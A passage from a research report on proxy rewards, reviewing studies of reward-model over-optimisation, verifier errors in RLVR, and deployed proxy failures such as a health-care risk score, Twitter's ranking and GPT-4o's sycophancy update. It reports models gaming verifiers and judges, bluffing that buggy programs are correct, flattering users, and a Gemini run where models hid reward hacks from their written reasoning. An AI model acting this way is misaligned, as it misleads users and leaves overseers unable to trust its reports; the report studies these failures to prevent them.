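Both limits follow from the fact that the best of $m$ normal draws is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean. The comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a prompt, so the most the data can support is choosing the best of those. A limit on KL divergence similarly restricts how many answers the policy can effectively choose between.

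The gain therefore grows slowly with data. If 1% of answers are relevant to each prompt, increasing the comparisons from 10,000 to a million raises the limit on the gain from about 3.3 standard deviations to 4.5. The KL limit should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so it should rise by about 4.6 when there are a hundred times as many. Setting it lower gives up some of the achievable gain, and setting it higher risks over-optimisation.

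To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxy models with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They measured the highest gold score on 128 new prompts, choosing from up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for a curve based on $\log M$ and 57% for a straight line in $M$. The test clearly rules out fast growth with data, but the evidence for $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$ is weaker and comes mainly from the larger proxies. They selected or reweighted existing answers without training a policy, so the rule still needs testing in reinforcement learning.

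### What reward ensembles can and cannot fix

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, analyse the policy that maximises reward minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from the starting model. A smaller $\lambda$ means harder optimisation. If the proxy overrates an answer $y$ by $e(y)$, then

$$\pi_{\text{proxy}}(y)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{true}}(y)\,e^{\,e(y)/\lambda},$$

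where $\pi_{\text{true}}$ is the policy that the true reward would have produced with the same penalty. The effect of an error is therefore exponential in its size and in $1/\lambda$. An answer overrated by 1 becomes about 2.7 times as likely relative to an accurately scored one when $\lambda=1$, and 148 times as likely when $\lambda=0.2$.

Suppose 99% of a model's answers have a true reward of 1 and the other 1% have a true reward of 0, but the proxy gives the bad ones a score of 3.

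| Penalty $\lambda$ | Share of bad answers | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7% | 0.97 |
| 1 | 6.9% | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 36% | 0.64 |
| 0.25 | 97% | 0.03 |

The loss levels off once nearly every answer is bad, so it is the reweighting that grows exponentially without limit, not the loss itself.

A reward ensemble averages the scores of several reward models. If only one of three models overrates the bad answers, the bad answers' average score is 1, the same as for good answers, and optimisation leaves their share at 1%. If all three make the mistake, averaging changes nothing. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove more generally that, as the ensemble grows, the result of optimising the average score approaches that of optimising the models' expected score, with an error that shrinks like one over the square root of the number of models. Ensembles therefore remove independent errors but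 keep shared ones. Shared errors are likely in practice, because developers often train every member from the same base model.

In their experiments, best-of-$n$ came close to the highest reward possible at each KL divergence, while three common training methods fell well short. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning moves further from the starting model for the same gain. But these experiments measured the reward being optimised, so they do not test how well ensembles protect the true reward.

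### False passes and false failures

A verifier can check the answers to many tasks in mathematics and programming. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives an answer a reward of 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 otherwise. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average.

A verifier can accept a wrong answer (a false pass) or reject a right one (a false failure). A model can learn to exploit false passes, because an accepted wrong answer earns as much reward as a right one. False failures don't reward wrong answers, but they can still lead training to make a model less accurate. Suppose 50% of a model's answers are right and accepted, and another 20% are right but rejected. If training raises the first share to 60% and reduces the second to zero, reward rises but accuracy falls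 from 70% to 60%.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study false passes alone. Let $p$ be the share of answers that the verifier accepts and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Correctness is then $p(1-q)$, and it falls whenever

$$p\,\frac{dq}{dt}>(1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt}.$$

For example, if the share of answers accepted rises from 50% to 60%, but the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 20% to 40%, then the share of all answers that are both accepted and correct falls from 40% to 36%.

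How $q$ changes depends partly on its starting value. In the simplest case, with one right answer, one false pass and one rejected answer, the accepted answer that is already more likely gains on the other. In a small contextual bandit, correctness improved throughout when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start. It rose and then fell when 30% were wrong at the start, and fell throughout when 50% were.

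Verifier scores are the same whether all accepted answers are right or some are wrong, so training proceeds identically in both cases. Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor using only the training record can reliably detect false passes (wrong answers that the verifier accepts), and that no correction based on that record can guarantee fewer of them without also losing right answers. This is the language-model counterpart of the email filter with no feedback. Knowledge of the task can help, since a person who reads the answers may see at once that some are wrong.

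### Correcting training with audits

An audit reveals whether an accepted answer is right. Moya and colleagues use audits to push the model away from false passes, after removing any part of the push that would change how fast acceptance grows. Any probability that false passes lose then goes to right answers. In the bandit, a version without this adjustment at first reduced right answers as well as false passes.

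The researchers tested the method on a language model with half a billion parameters. The model had to replace each digit in a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint that was wrong except for its last two digits, so copying the hint earned full reward. The researchers first trained the model on a mixture of right answers, wrong answers that the verifier accepted, and answers it rejected. They then ran 20 rounds of GRPO.

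| Training | Accepted by the verifier | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| GRPO with all accepted answers audited | not given here | 97.2% |
| GRPO with a quarter of accepted answers audited | not given here | 95.2% |

The small difference between the last two rows is encouraging, because the theorem behind the method assumes that audits cover every false pass. But the audits were always accurate, and the false passes were all of one simple kind. If wrong answers took many forms, or if auditors made the same mistakes as the verifier, auditing a quarter might not be enough.

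### Predicting which flaw a model will exploit

Some verifiers are language models that compare an answer with a reference solution, and these judges can accept empty or meaningless text. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) predicts which of a judge's flaws a model will exploit first, which can help an auditor with limited time decide where to look. Training can reinforce a flaw only if the model produces the relevant kind of answer and the judge accepts it. The paper's exposure score multiplies the rate at which the model produces such answers, the rate at which the judge accepts them, and the number of answers per training step.

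With 256 answers per step, a pattern that the model produces 4% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time earns about six rewards per step. A pattern that the model produces 1% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the time earns about two. Training should therefore favour the first pattern, although the second is more likely to fool the judge when it appears.

The researchers studied 14 patterns of empty answer in a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters. Only 19 of 174,760 answers from the original model matched any of them, too few for the model to start exploiting them. The researchers therefore planted the patterns in fine-tuning data at different rates. The model exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. In six further runs, they planted only two patterns, in 3% to 3.8% of the data, and recorded their predictions before training. The table shows how often each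 score identified the pattern that the model exploited first.

| Runs with exploitation | Exposure | Judge's acceptance rate alone | Model's production rate alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 main runs | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| 6 runs with two planted patterns | 6 | 2 | 4 |

A judge's overall accuracy poorly predicted whether it would be exploited. One judge with a balanced accuracy of 97.9% was exploited in all three runs on hard problems. The earlier judge it was built from had a balanced accuracy of 93.3% and was exploited in one.

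Exploitation happened only on hard problems. GRPO divides rewards by their spread within each group, so an accepted answer counts for more when most others fail. On hard problems, each accepted exploit pushed the model about 2.6 times as strongly as on easy ones. But the hard and easy problems came from different sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

Exposure predicts only the first flaw. In some runs, another pattern that the judge accepted more often took over later. When Lyu and colleagues blocked a pattern that had taken over in an earlier run, a different one replaced it after a delay of only 10 or 20 steps. Their recorded predictions were right about the first pattern in three of four such tests, while the judge's acceptance rate predicted it in none. The method also covers only flaws that somebody has already listed, and a larger model might find others.

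### One mistake shared across many prompts

Production and acceptance rates are averages over prompts, so they do not show how training on one prompt affects another. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, isolate this effect with a tiny model that learns single-digit multiplication. For each of the 64 problems, the verifier accepts the right answer and one wrong answer. The researchers vary how many problems share the same wrong answer while keeping the verifier's error rate fixed.

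In theory, the best policy under a KL penalty keeps the same ratio between equally rewarded answers as the starting model. If the model gives the right answer to a problem four times as often as a wrong answer that the scorer accepts, it would still do so after training, so the share of its passes that are false would stay the same even if it passed more often.

Real training differs from this because all prompts share the same weights. If the verifier accepts a wrong answer on one problem, the model becomes more likely to give that answer on other problems too, and if the verifier rejects it, the model becomes less likely to. Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. The table shows the change in percentage points, averaged over ten runs.

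| Training method | Wrong answer accepted on one problem | Same wrong answer accepted on all 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradients, small steps | −10.4 | +2.8 |
| Exact gradients, larger steps | −9.8 | +60.0 |
| GRPO with sampled answers | −10.3 | +66.3 |

The +2.8 figure summarises final shares that ranged from 2% to 56%, with a median below the starting level. The amplification is clear in the other two rows. When the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the model, so that nothing learned on one problem could affect another, the dependence on sharing disappeared.

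This affects which errors a developer should fix. Li and colleagues compared a patch that removed one wrong answer shared by every problem with a patch that removed the same number of unrelated errors. True accuracy was higher with the first patch, by 8 percentage points with small training steps and 38 with larger ones. The verifier's score was at least 0.973 in every case, so a developer could not have used it to tell which patch was better.

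The model had about 100,000 parameters and gave only two-digit answers, so a shared mistake was always the same string. In a real language model, a shared mistake might be a common way of reasoning badly or of fooling a test, which would be harder to identify.

### When are noisy verifiers tolerable?

Earlier studies seem to disagree about how much verifier error matters. Li and colleagues cite Plesner and colleagues' finding that noise of up to 20% left performance within one point of training with a clean verifier. They also cite Rad and colleagues' result that noise changes how quickly training converges but not where it ends up, as long as the verifier passes right answers more often than wrong ones. But Egashira and colleagues found that systematic errors could delay or stall training, or make it collapse, and Khalifa and colleagues found that training amplified hacking that began with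 a trace of contaminated data.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the type of error. Suppose a verifier passes every right answer and 20% of wrong ones. If its mistakes are random each time, each wrong answer earns 0.2 on average and a right one earns 1, so training still favours right answers. If it always passes the same fifth of wrong answers, the error rate is the same, but the model can earn full reward every time without solving the problem. Random sensor noise differs from the short circuit in the shower in the same way.

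Systematic errors also differ in how widely the same mistake works. Li and colleagues point out that in a study by Zhang that found little amplification, the errors came from gaps in the tests for individual programming tasks, while in the study by Khalifa and colleagues, the same exploit worked on every task. Li and colleagues offer the link between this difference and amplification as a hypothesis, since nobody has measured in those language models how much of a mistake's probability falls on prompts that accept it. Their own small experiment gives it some support. When they varied the number of problems sharing an error and the error rate over the same range, the number of problems accounted for 43% of the variation in how far training shifted the balance towards wrong answers, and the error rate for 12%.

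### When training teaches bluffing

Some verifiers can check one kind of answer but not its alternative. For example, a test can confirm that a program has a bug, but passing a set of tests does not prove that it has none. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) study a setup in which a model receives a reward of $b$ whenever it calls a program correct, and $r$ when it calls a program buggy and supplies an input that exposes the bug. They call it a bluff when the model says a buggy program is correct. The model always receives $b$ for a bluff, but it receives $r$ for an honest attempt only if its input exposes the bug.

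If the model's attempts succeed with probability $p$, an attempt earns $pr$ on average. Honesty should therefore survive when

$$\frac{pr}{b}>1.$$

With a success rate of 0.7 and a reward of 1 for a working input, a reward of 0.5 for "correct" gives a ratio of 1.4, which favours honesty. Raising the reward for "correct" to 0.8 lowers the ratio to 0.875, which favours bluffing. The researchers tested this rule with two code models, logic puzzles, and school mathematics problems on which "I don't know" earned the certain reward. No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, which they define as giving the honest verdict at most 20% of the time.

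Runs with a ratio slightly below 1 could also recover, because practice raises $p$. To isolate this effect, the researchers compared the real checker with a lottery that rewarded honest answers at random, with a probability equal to the model's initial success rate. Both gave the same average reward at the start, but only the checker rewarded improvement. On logic puzzles with a ratio of 0.95, all four models trained with the checker first became much less honest and then recovered, to 68–85% honest. The four models trained with the lottery all collapsed. In the checker runs, the success rate had risen from 0.77 to about 0.87, which brought the ratio above 1.

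The simple rule leaves out correct programs. Learning to output "correct" for those programs, where it is the right answer, makes the model output it for buggy programs too. This effect weakens once the model has learned to recognise correct programs, so a run slightly above the threshold can look like a failure early on. In the code models, honesty fell almost to zero before it began to recover.

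Too large a reward for finding bugs causes the opposite problem, where models call correct programs buggy. With a ratio of 2, both code models recognised correct programs about as often as before training. With a ratio of 3, they called about half of the correct programs buggy. The reward that most encourages honesty on buggy programs is therefore not the best one.

Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with a generous reward for honest attempts and cutting it after the model improves. On harder logic puzzles, three models trained this way stayed at least 67% honest after the cut. Three models trained with the lower reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15% honest, then rose to between 20% and 47% by the end.

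They also found that training had changed the collapsed models' reports more than their ability to tell the cases apart. Before training, they fitted a simple classifier to the internal activations of a model that solved logic puzzles. In all ten collapsed models trained from it, the classifier's scores still separated true claims from false ones, though most false claims had moved past its original cutoff.

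### Accurate checks that leave out the request

A verifier can check a rule without error and still be a poor proxy for quality. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) studies prompts that combine a request with a rule that a program can check, such as including exactly five numbers. One leading model's answer to a request scored 9.33 out of 10 for quality without the rule. With the rule added, the model returned little more than five numbers, which passed the check but scored only 2 for quality.

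The publicly released OLMo 3 models show the same pattern. In all three pairs that Yoon and colleagues compared, the version trained further on verifiable rewards followed more rules but gave worse answers. That training included other tasks, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. They therefore trained five model configurations, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on rule-checking rewards alone. They compared this training with CALIF, a method that also takes into account how likely the answer would be if the prompt contained only the request.

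| Training | Rules followed (out of 100) | Answer quality (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 27.0 | 4.51 |
| Rule-checking reward | 44.9 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.6 | 4.59 |

An answer that ignores the request is usually unlikely given the request alone. But simply rewarding likelihood produced repetitive text, which is easy to predict. CALIF therefore sets a likelihood range for each prompt, using the starting model's answers with and without the rules. An answer within the range gets a small bonus if it also satisfies at least part of the rules. An answer below the range gets only the ordinary reward, and a suspiciously likely answer gets no reward.

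CALIF kept less than half of the improvement in rule-following, but answer quality did not fall on average. On three other tests of instruction following, it improved on the starting model in 40 of 45 comparisons, while the rule-checking reward did so in 14. These broader tests matter because the quality scores came from another language model, which could have scored CALIF's answers higher for reasons unrelated to how well they met the request.

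## Observations of proxies in deployed systems

In the experiments with verifiers and reward models, researchers chose the task, the flaw and the definition of a good answer. In deployed systems, operators adopt a proxy because it is convenient and don't anticipate its flaws, which affect real patients and users. But investigators seldom have a measured true reward or a control group, and they often depend on what the operator discloses. The four cases below differ in how much of this evidence is available.

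| System | Intended goal | Proxy | Comparison that exposed the gap | Kind of learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health-care risk score | find patients with the greatest needs | predicted cost of care | Black and White patients with the same score | one-off prediction |
| Twitter's ranking | show people what they want to see | predicted engagement | the algorithm's choices and the latest tweets from accounts the user follows | one-off predictions |
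| GPT-4o update | helpful, balanced answers | a mix of reward signals, including user ratings | behaviour before and after release | reinforcement learning |
| Google training run | fewer shortcuts | a penalty that also covered written reasoning | the model's solutions and its reasoning | reinforcement learning |

### Health-care costs in place of health needs

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so an algorithm scores patients to help decide who gets one. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a widely used algorithm that predicted each patient's health-care costs. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this type to about 200 million people in the US each year.

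The researchers had the algorithm's scores, medical records and insurance claims for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Outsiders rarely get this much, because most such algorithms are proprietary. The records also supplied a reasonable measure of the true reward, the number of active chronic illnesses. If the score $R$ captured health needs $H$ equally well for both groups, then at every score

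$$\mathbb E[H\mid R,\text{Black}]=\mathbb E[H\mid R,\text{White}].$$

The algorithm failed this test. At the 97th percentile of risk, above which the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, 26.3% more than the 3.8 among White patients.

Black patients had 58% more active illnesses than White patients on average (1.90 against 1.20), but their care cost only 12% more ($8,442 against $7,540), and their average score was only slightly higher (52nd percentile against 50th). Comparing average scores alone would not have revealed the problem, and might have suggested that the algorithm gave Black patients more priority. Black patients also had more emergency visits and hospital stays but fewer outpatient visits. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the gap between illness and cost to unequal access to care, which means that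 less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Predicting costs more accurately would therefore not have fixed the algorithm.

To estimate how many patients this affected, the researchers simulated a programme without the gap. They replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used illnesses recorded in the year the algorithm was meant to predict, so the figure measures the size of the gap and does not forecast what a better algorithm would achieve. According to the journal's summary of Obermeyer and colleagues' work, an algorithm that no longer used costs as a proxy for needs eliminated the racial bias in predicting who needed extra care.

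Need is itself a proxy for benefit. Health systems want to enrol the patients who would benefit most from the programme, and they assume that these are the patients with the greatest needs. But someone who is very ill might still gain little from an extra nurse. The comparison of illnesses tests whether cost tracks need, but it does not test this assumption about who benefits.

The fault was in the choice of what to predict, so optimising less hard, which helped in the simulators, would not have corrected it. The algorithm predicted from the previous year's data and did not learn by trying actions, so it did not discover and exploit a flaw.

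### Engagement in place of what users want

Twitter, now called X, ranked tweets by predicting how each user would react to them. In April 2023 the algorithm used ten types of engagement, including replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. Twitter's randomised experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with this ranking than with tweets in reverse-chronological order. This increase in engagement does not show whether people valued what they saw.

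Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) surveyed 806 US Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in a single random order and reported whether they wanted to see more like them.

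The chronological tweets act as a control. Without them, an angry timeline might only show that the user follows angry people. The table gives the average differences between the algorithm's tweets and the chronological ones, in standard deviations of the chronological tweets.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anxiety expressed by the author | +0.23 |
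| Sadness expressed by the author | +0.22 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about those opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |

If a measure follows a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 moves the average to about the 68th percentile of the chronological tweets, and a difference of 0.24 moves it to about the 59th. These shifts are moderate, but the algorithm applied them to timelines across a large platform. One of the hypotheses that Milli and colleagues registered in advance failed. They expected the algorithm's tweets to leave readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because pleasant feelings bring people back. Readers did report feeling happier, but they also reported feeling angrier, sadder and more anxious.

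These differences alone don't show that the proxy failed, because users might prefer the angrier tweets among those from people they follow. The same objection applies to a concurrent audit by Bouchaud and colleagues, which also found that the algorithm selected more emotional content than a chronological baseline. But survey participants did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm had chosen for them, so on political content, higher engagement did not mean that the ranking served users' stated wishes better.

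What people say they want is also an imperfect measure of the true reward. In an exploratory analysis, Milli and colleagues built a third timeline from the tweets each participant said they valued most. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, but it may have favoured views that the participant already held. Someone who thinks a platform should expose people to disagreement could count that as a failure.

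The participants were paid crowd workers who used Chrome, and they judged tweets in a survey rather than while scrolling. The study measured their immediate reactions, so it can't show whether months of such timelines make people more hostile.

The algorithm ranks tweets using predictions about each one, which doesn't require it to plan ahead. The wider process is more like sequential learning. Platforms run A/B tests, which show different versions of the algorithm to different users, and look for the versions that bring people back. Over many rounds, this optimises for retention even if no single version does.

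### User ratings and an overly agreeable chatbot

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem.

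A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the model learns from a weighted mix of reward signals covering, among other things, correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like a response. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

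Changing the weights on reward signals can reverse which answer training favours, even if the signals themselves stay the same. OpenAI has not published its numbers, so this example uses invented ones. A frank answer scores 0.7 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.4 and 0.9. If ratings carry 20% of the weight, the frank answer wins by 0.66 to 0.50. If they carry 50%, the flattering one wins by 0.65 to 0.60. The order changes when ratings pass about 43% of the weight.

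OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Results on its standard tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because of the users' response. After two days of monitoring, it concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt on the Sunday night and on the Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

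The A/B test was a weak check partly because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to training. If people tend to rate agreeable answers highly, both the training signal and the test will favour sycophancy. The expert testers were a more independent source of evidence, and OpenAI later wrote that it should have paid closer attention to them.

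This case is the least well measured of the four. OpenAI published no figure for how much more sycophantic the model became or how many people it harmed. The evidence about the cause is also limited, and OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. The update included changes to memory and fresher data as well as the new use of ratings. Restoring the old version removed all of these changes at once, so the recovery doesn't show which mattered most.

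In its first statement, OpenAI also blamed the problem on focusing too much on short-term feedback and not fully accounting for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A rating given straight after a response can't reflect effects that appear later. For example, a user might rate a response highly for encouraging an impulsive decision, then regret the decision a month later. On this interpretation, the ratings measured only an early part of the return.

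### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning. The model could then avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them.

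According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, but features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

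A rough calculation shows how misleading the reasoning had become. If there were 100 hacks at the start and the 26% rise applies to their number, silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones would have fallen from about 89 to 80. Someone who counted suspicious words would have seen a 61% improvement while silent hacks quadrupled. Google found this gap because it also examined the solutions. The software assistant that suppressed error messages created a similar problem for an evaluator who saw only the log.

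The run was small and not part of any production model, so this observation comes from a developer's ordinary work rather than from a deployed product. In a comparable control run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the process that set the rewards, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports the view that the penalty caused the fall in mentions, although a single pair of runs could differ for other reasons. It does not show that the penalty caused the 26% rise, since hacking might have become more common in training anyway. Google gives the case as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

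### Combining scarce outcomes with plentiful signals

Operators often have some data on the outcome they care about, but too little to train on alone. An online shop sees clicks at once, while purchases may take weeks to appear in its data. A streaming service knows what everyone watched but receives few explicit ratings. Takehi, Asami and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Off-Policy Learning with Partially-Observed Reward*, study how to use both kinds of data. They call the scarce outcome the target reward, which corresponds to the true reward in this report, and the plentiful signals secondary rewards.

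Off-policy learning in a contextual bandit uses only records of what an earlier policy did, which avoids the risk of trying bad actions on real users. Most records lack the target reward, so learning from it alone gives noisy results. Learning from secondary rewards alone uses every record, but any mismatch with the target remains however much data there is.

The method, HyPeR, starts with a prediction and corrects it in two stages. Its logic is easiest to see in an estimate of how much target reward a new policy $\pi$ would earn. For a record with context $x$, action $a$ and secondary rewards $s$, the estimate is

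$$\mathbb E_{a'\sim\pi}\big[\hat q(x,a')\big]+w\big(\hat q(x,a,s)-\hat q(x,a)\big)+\frac{o}{p}\,w\big(r-\hat q(x,a,s)\big).$$

Here $\hat q(x,a)$ predicts the target reward from the context and action, and $\hat q(x,a,s)$ also uses the secondary rewards. The weight $w$ is the new policy's probability of the action divided by the old policy's. The target reward $r$ is visible with probability $p$, and $o$ is 1 when it is visible and 0 otherwise. HyPeR uses a version of this formula to work out which way to change the policy.

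The last term works like the correction in the Audited Surrogate Bandit, except that the learner can't choose which true outcomes to observe. Suppose a service predicts a rating of 0.5 for every video. A user watches one to the end, which raises the prediction to 0.7, but the user's true rating would be 0.6. If $w$ is 1 and $p$ is 0.2, the estimate is 0.7 when the rating is missing and 0.2 when it is available, which averages to the correct 0.6. A method that recorded 0 for unrated videos and divided the available ratings by $p$ would also average 0.6, but its estimate would be 0 four times in five and 3 otherwise.

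The average is guaranteed to be correct only if the old policy had some chance of taking every action in every context. If the old policy never showed a certain type of video, there would be no records to correct a wrong prediction about it.

Takehi and colleagues also consider an operator who wants to maximise a weighted sum of target and secondary rewards. They find that training with different weights from those in the operator's sum can work better, because the estimate for the secondary rewards is much less noisy. In simulations where few target rewards were visible, giving secondary rewards some weight in training improved even the target reward.

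The learner chooses the weight on secondary rewards by training on part of the data and estimating the resulting policy's value on the rest. Training on less data makes the target estimate noisier than it will be in the final run, which would push the weight too high. HyPeR compensates by sampling the training records with replacement until there are as many as in the full dataset.

The researchers tested HyPeR on simulated data and on KuaiRec, the video dataset that Lee and Kosorok used. In the simulations, methods that used the target reward improved relative to those that used only secondary rewards as the number of records grew, as one would expect if more data removes noise but not mismatch. On KuaiRec, the target reward was the time watched divided by the length of the video, and the default setup had 1,000 training records and a 20% chance of seeing that reward. HyPeR clearly outperformed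 the alternatives on the combined objective, and tuning the weight helped most when data were scarce.

The KuaiRec test was easier than many real problems. Two of its four secondary rewards came directly from the target. One recorded whether the user had watched for at least twice the video's length, and the other whether they had watched for less than half of it. So even when the target was hidden, the learner knew which of three ranges it fell in. A hospital with only early test results would know much less about a patient's long-term health. The researchers did not try the method on a live service, and they leave problems with many steps to later work.

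The theory also assumes that the chance of seeing the target depends only on the context. This held by design in the experiments, which hid targets at random. In real data, whether the target is missing often depends on the action or the outcome itself. The assumption fails for a shop that learns about purchases only for products that customers clicked, and for a service whose ratings come mostly from delighted or angry users.
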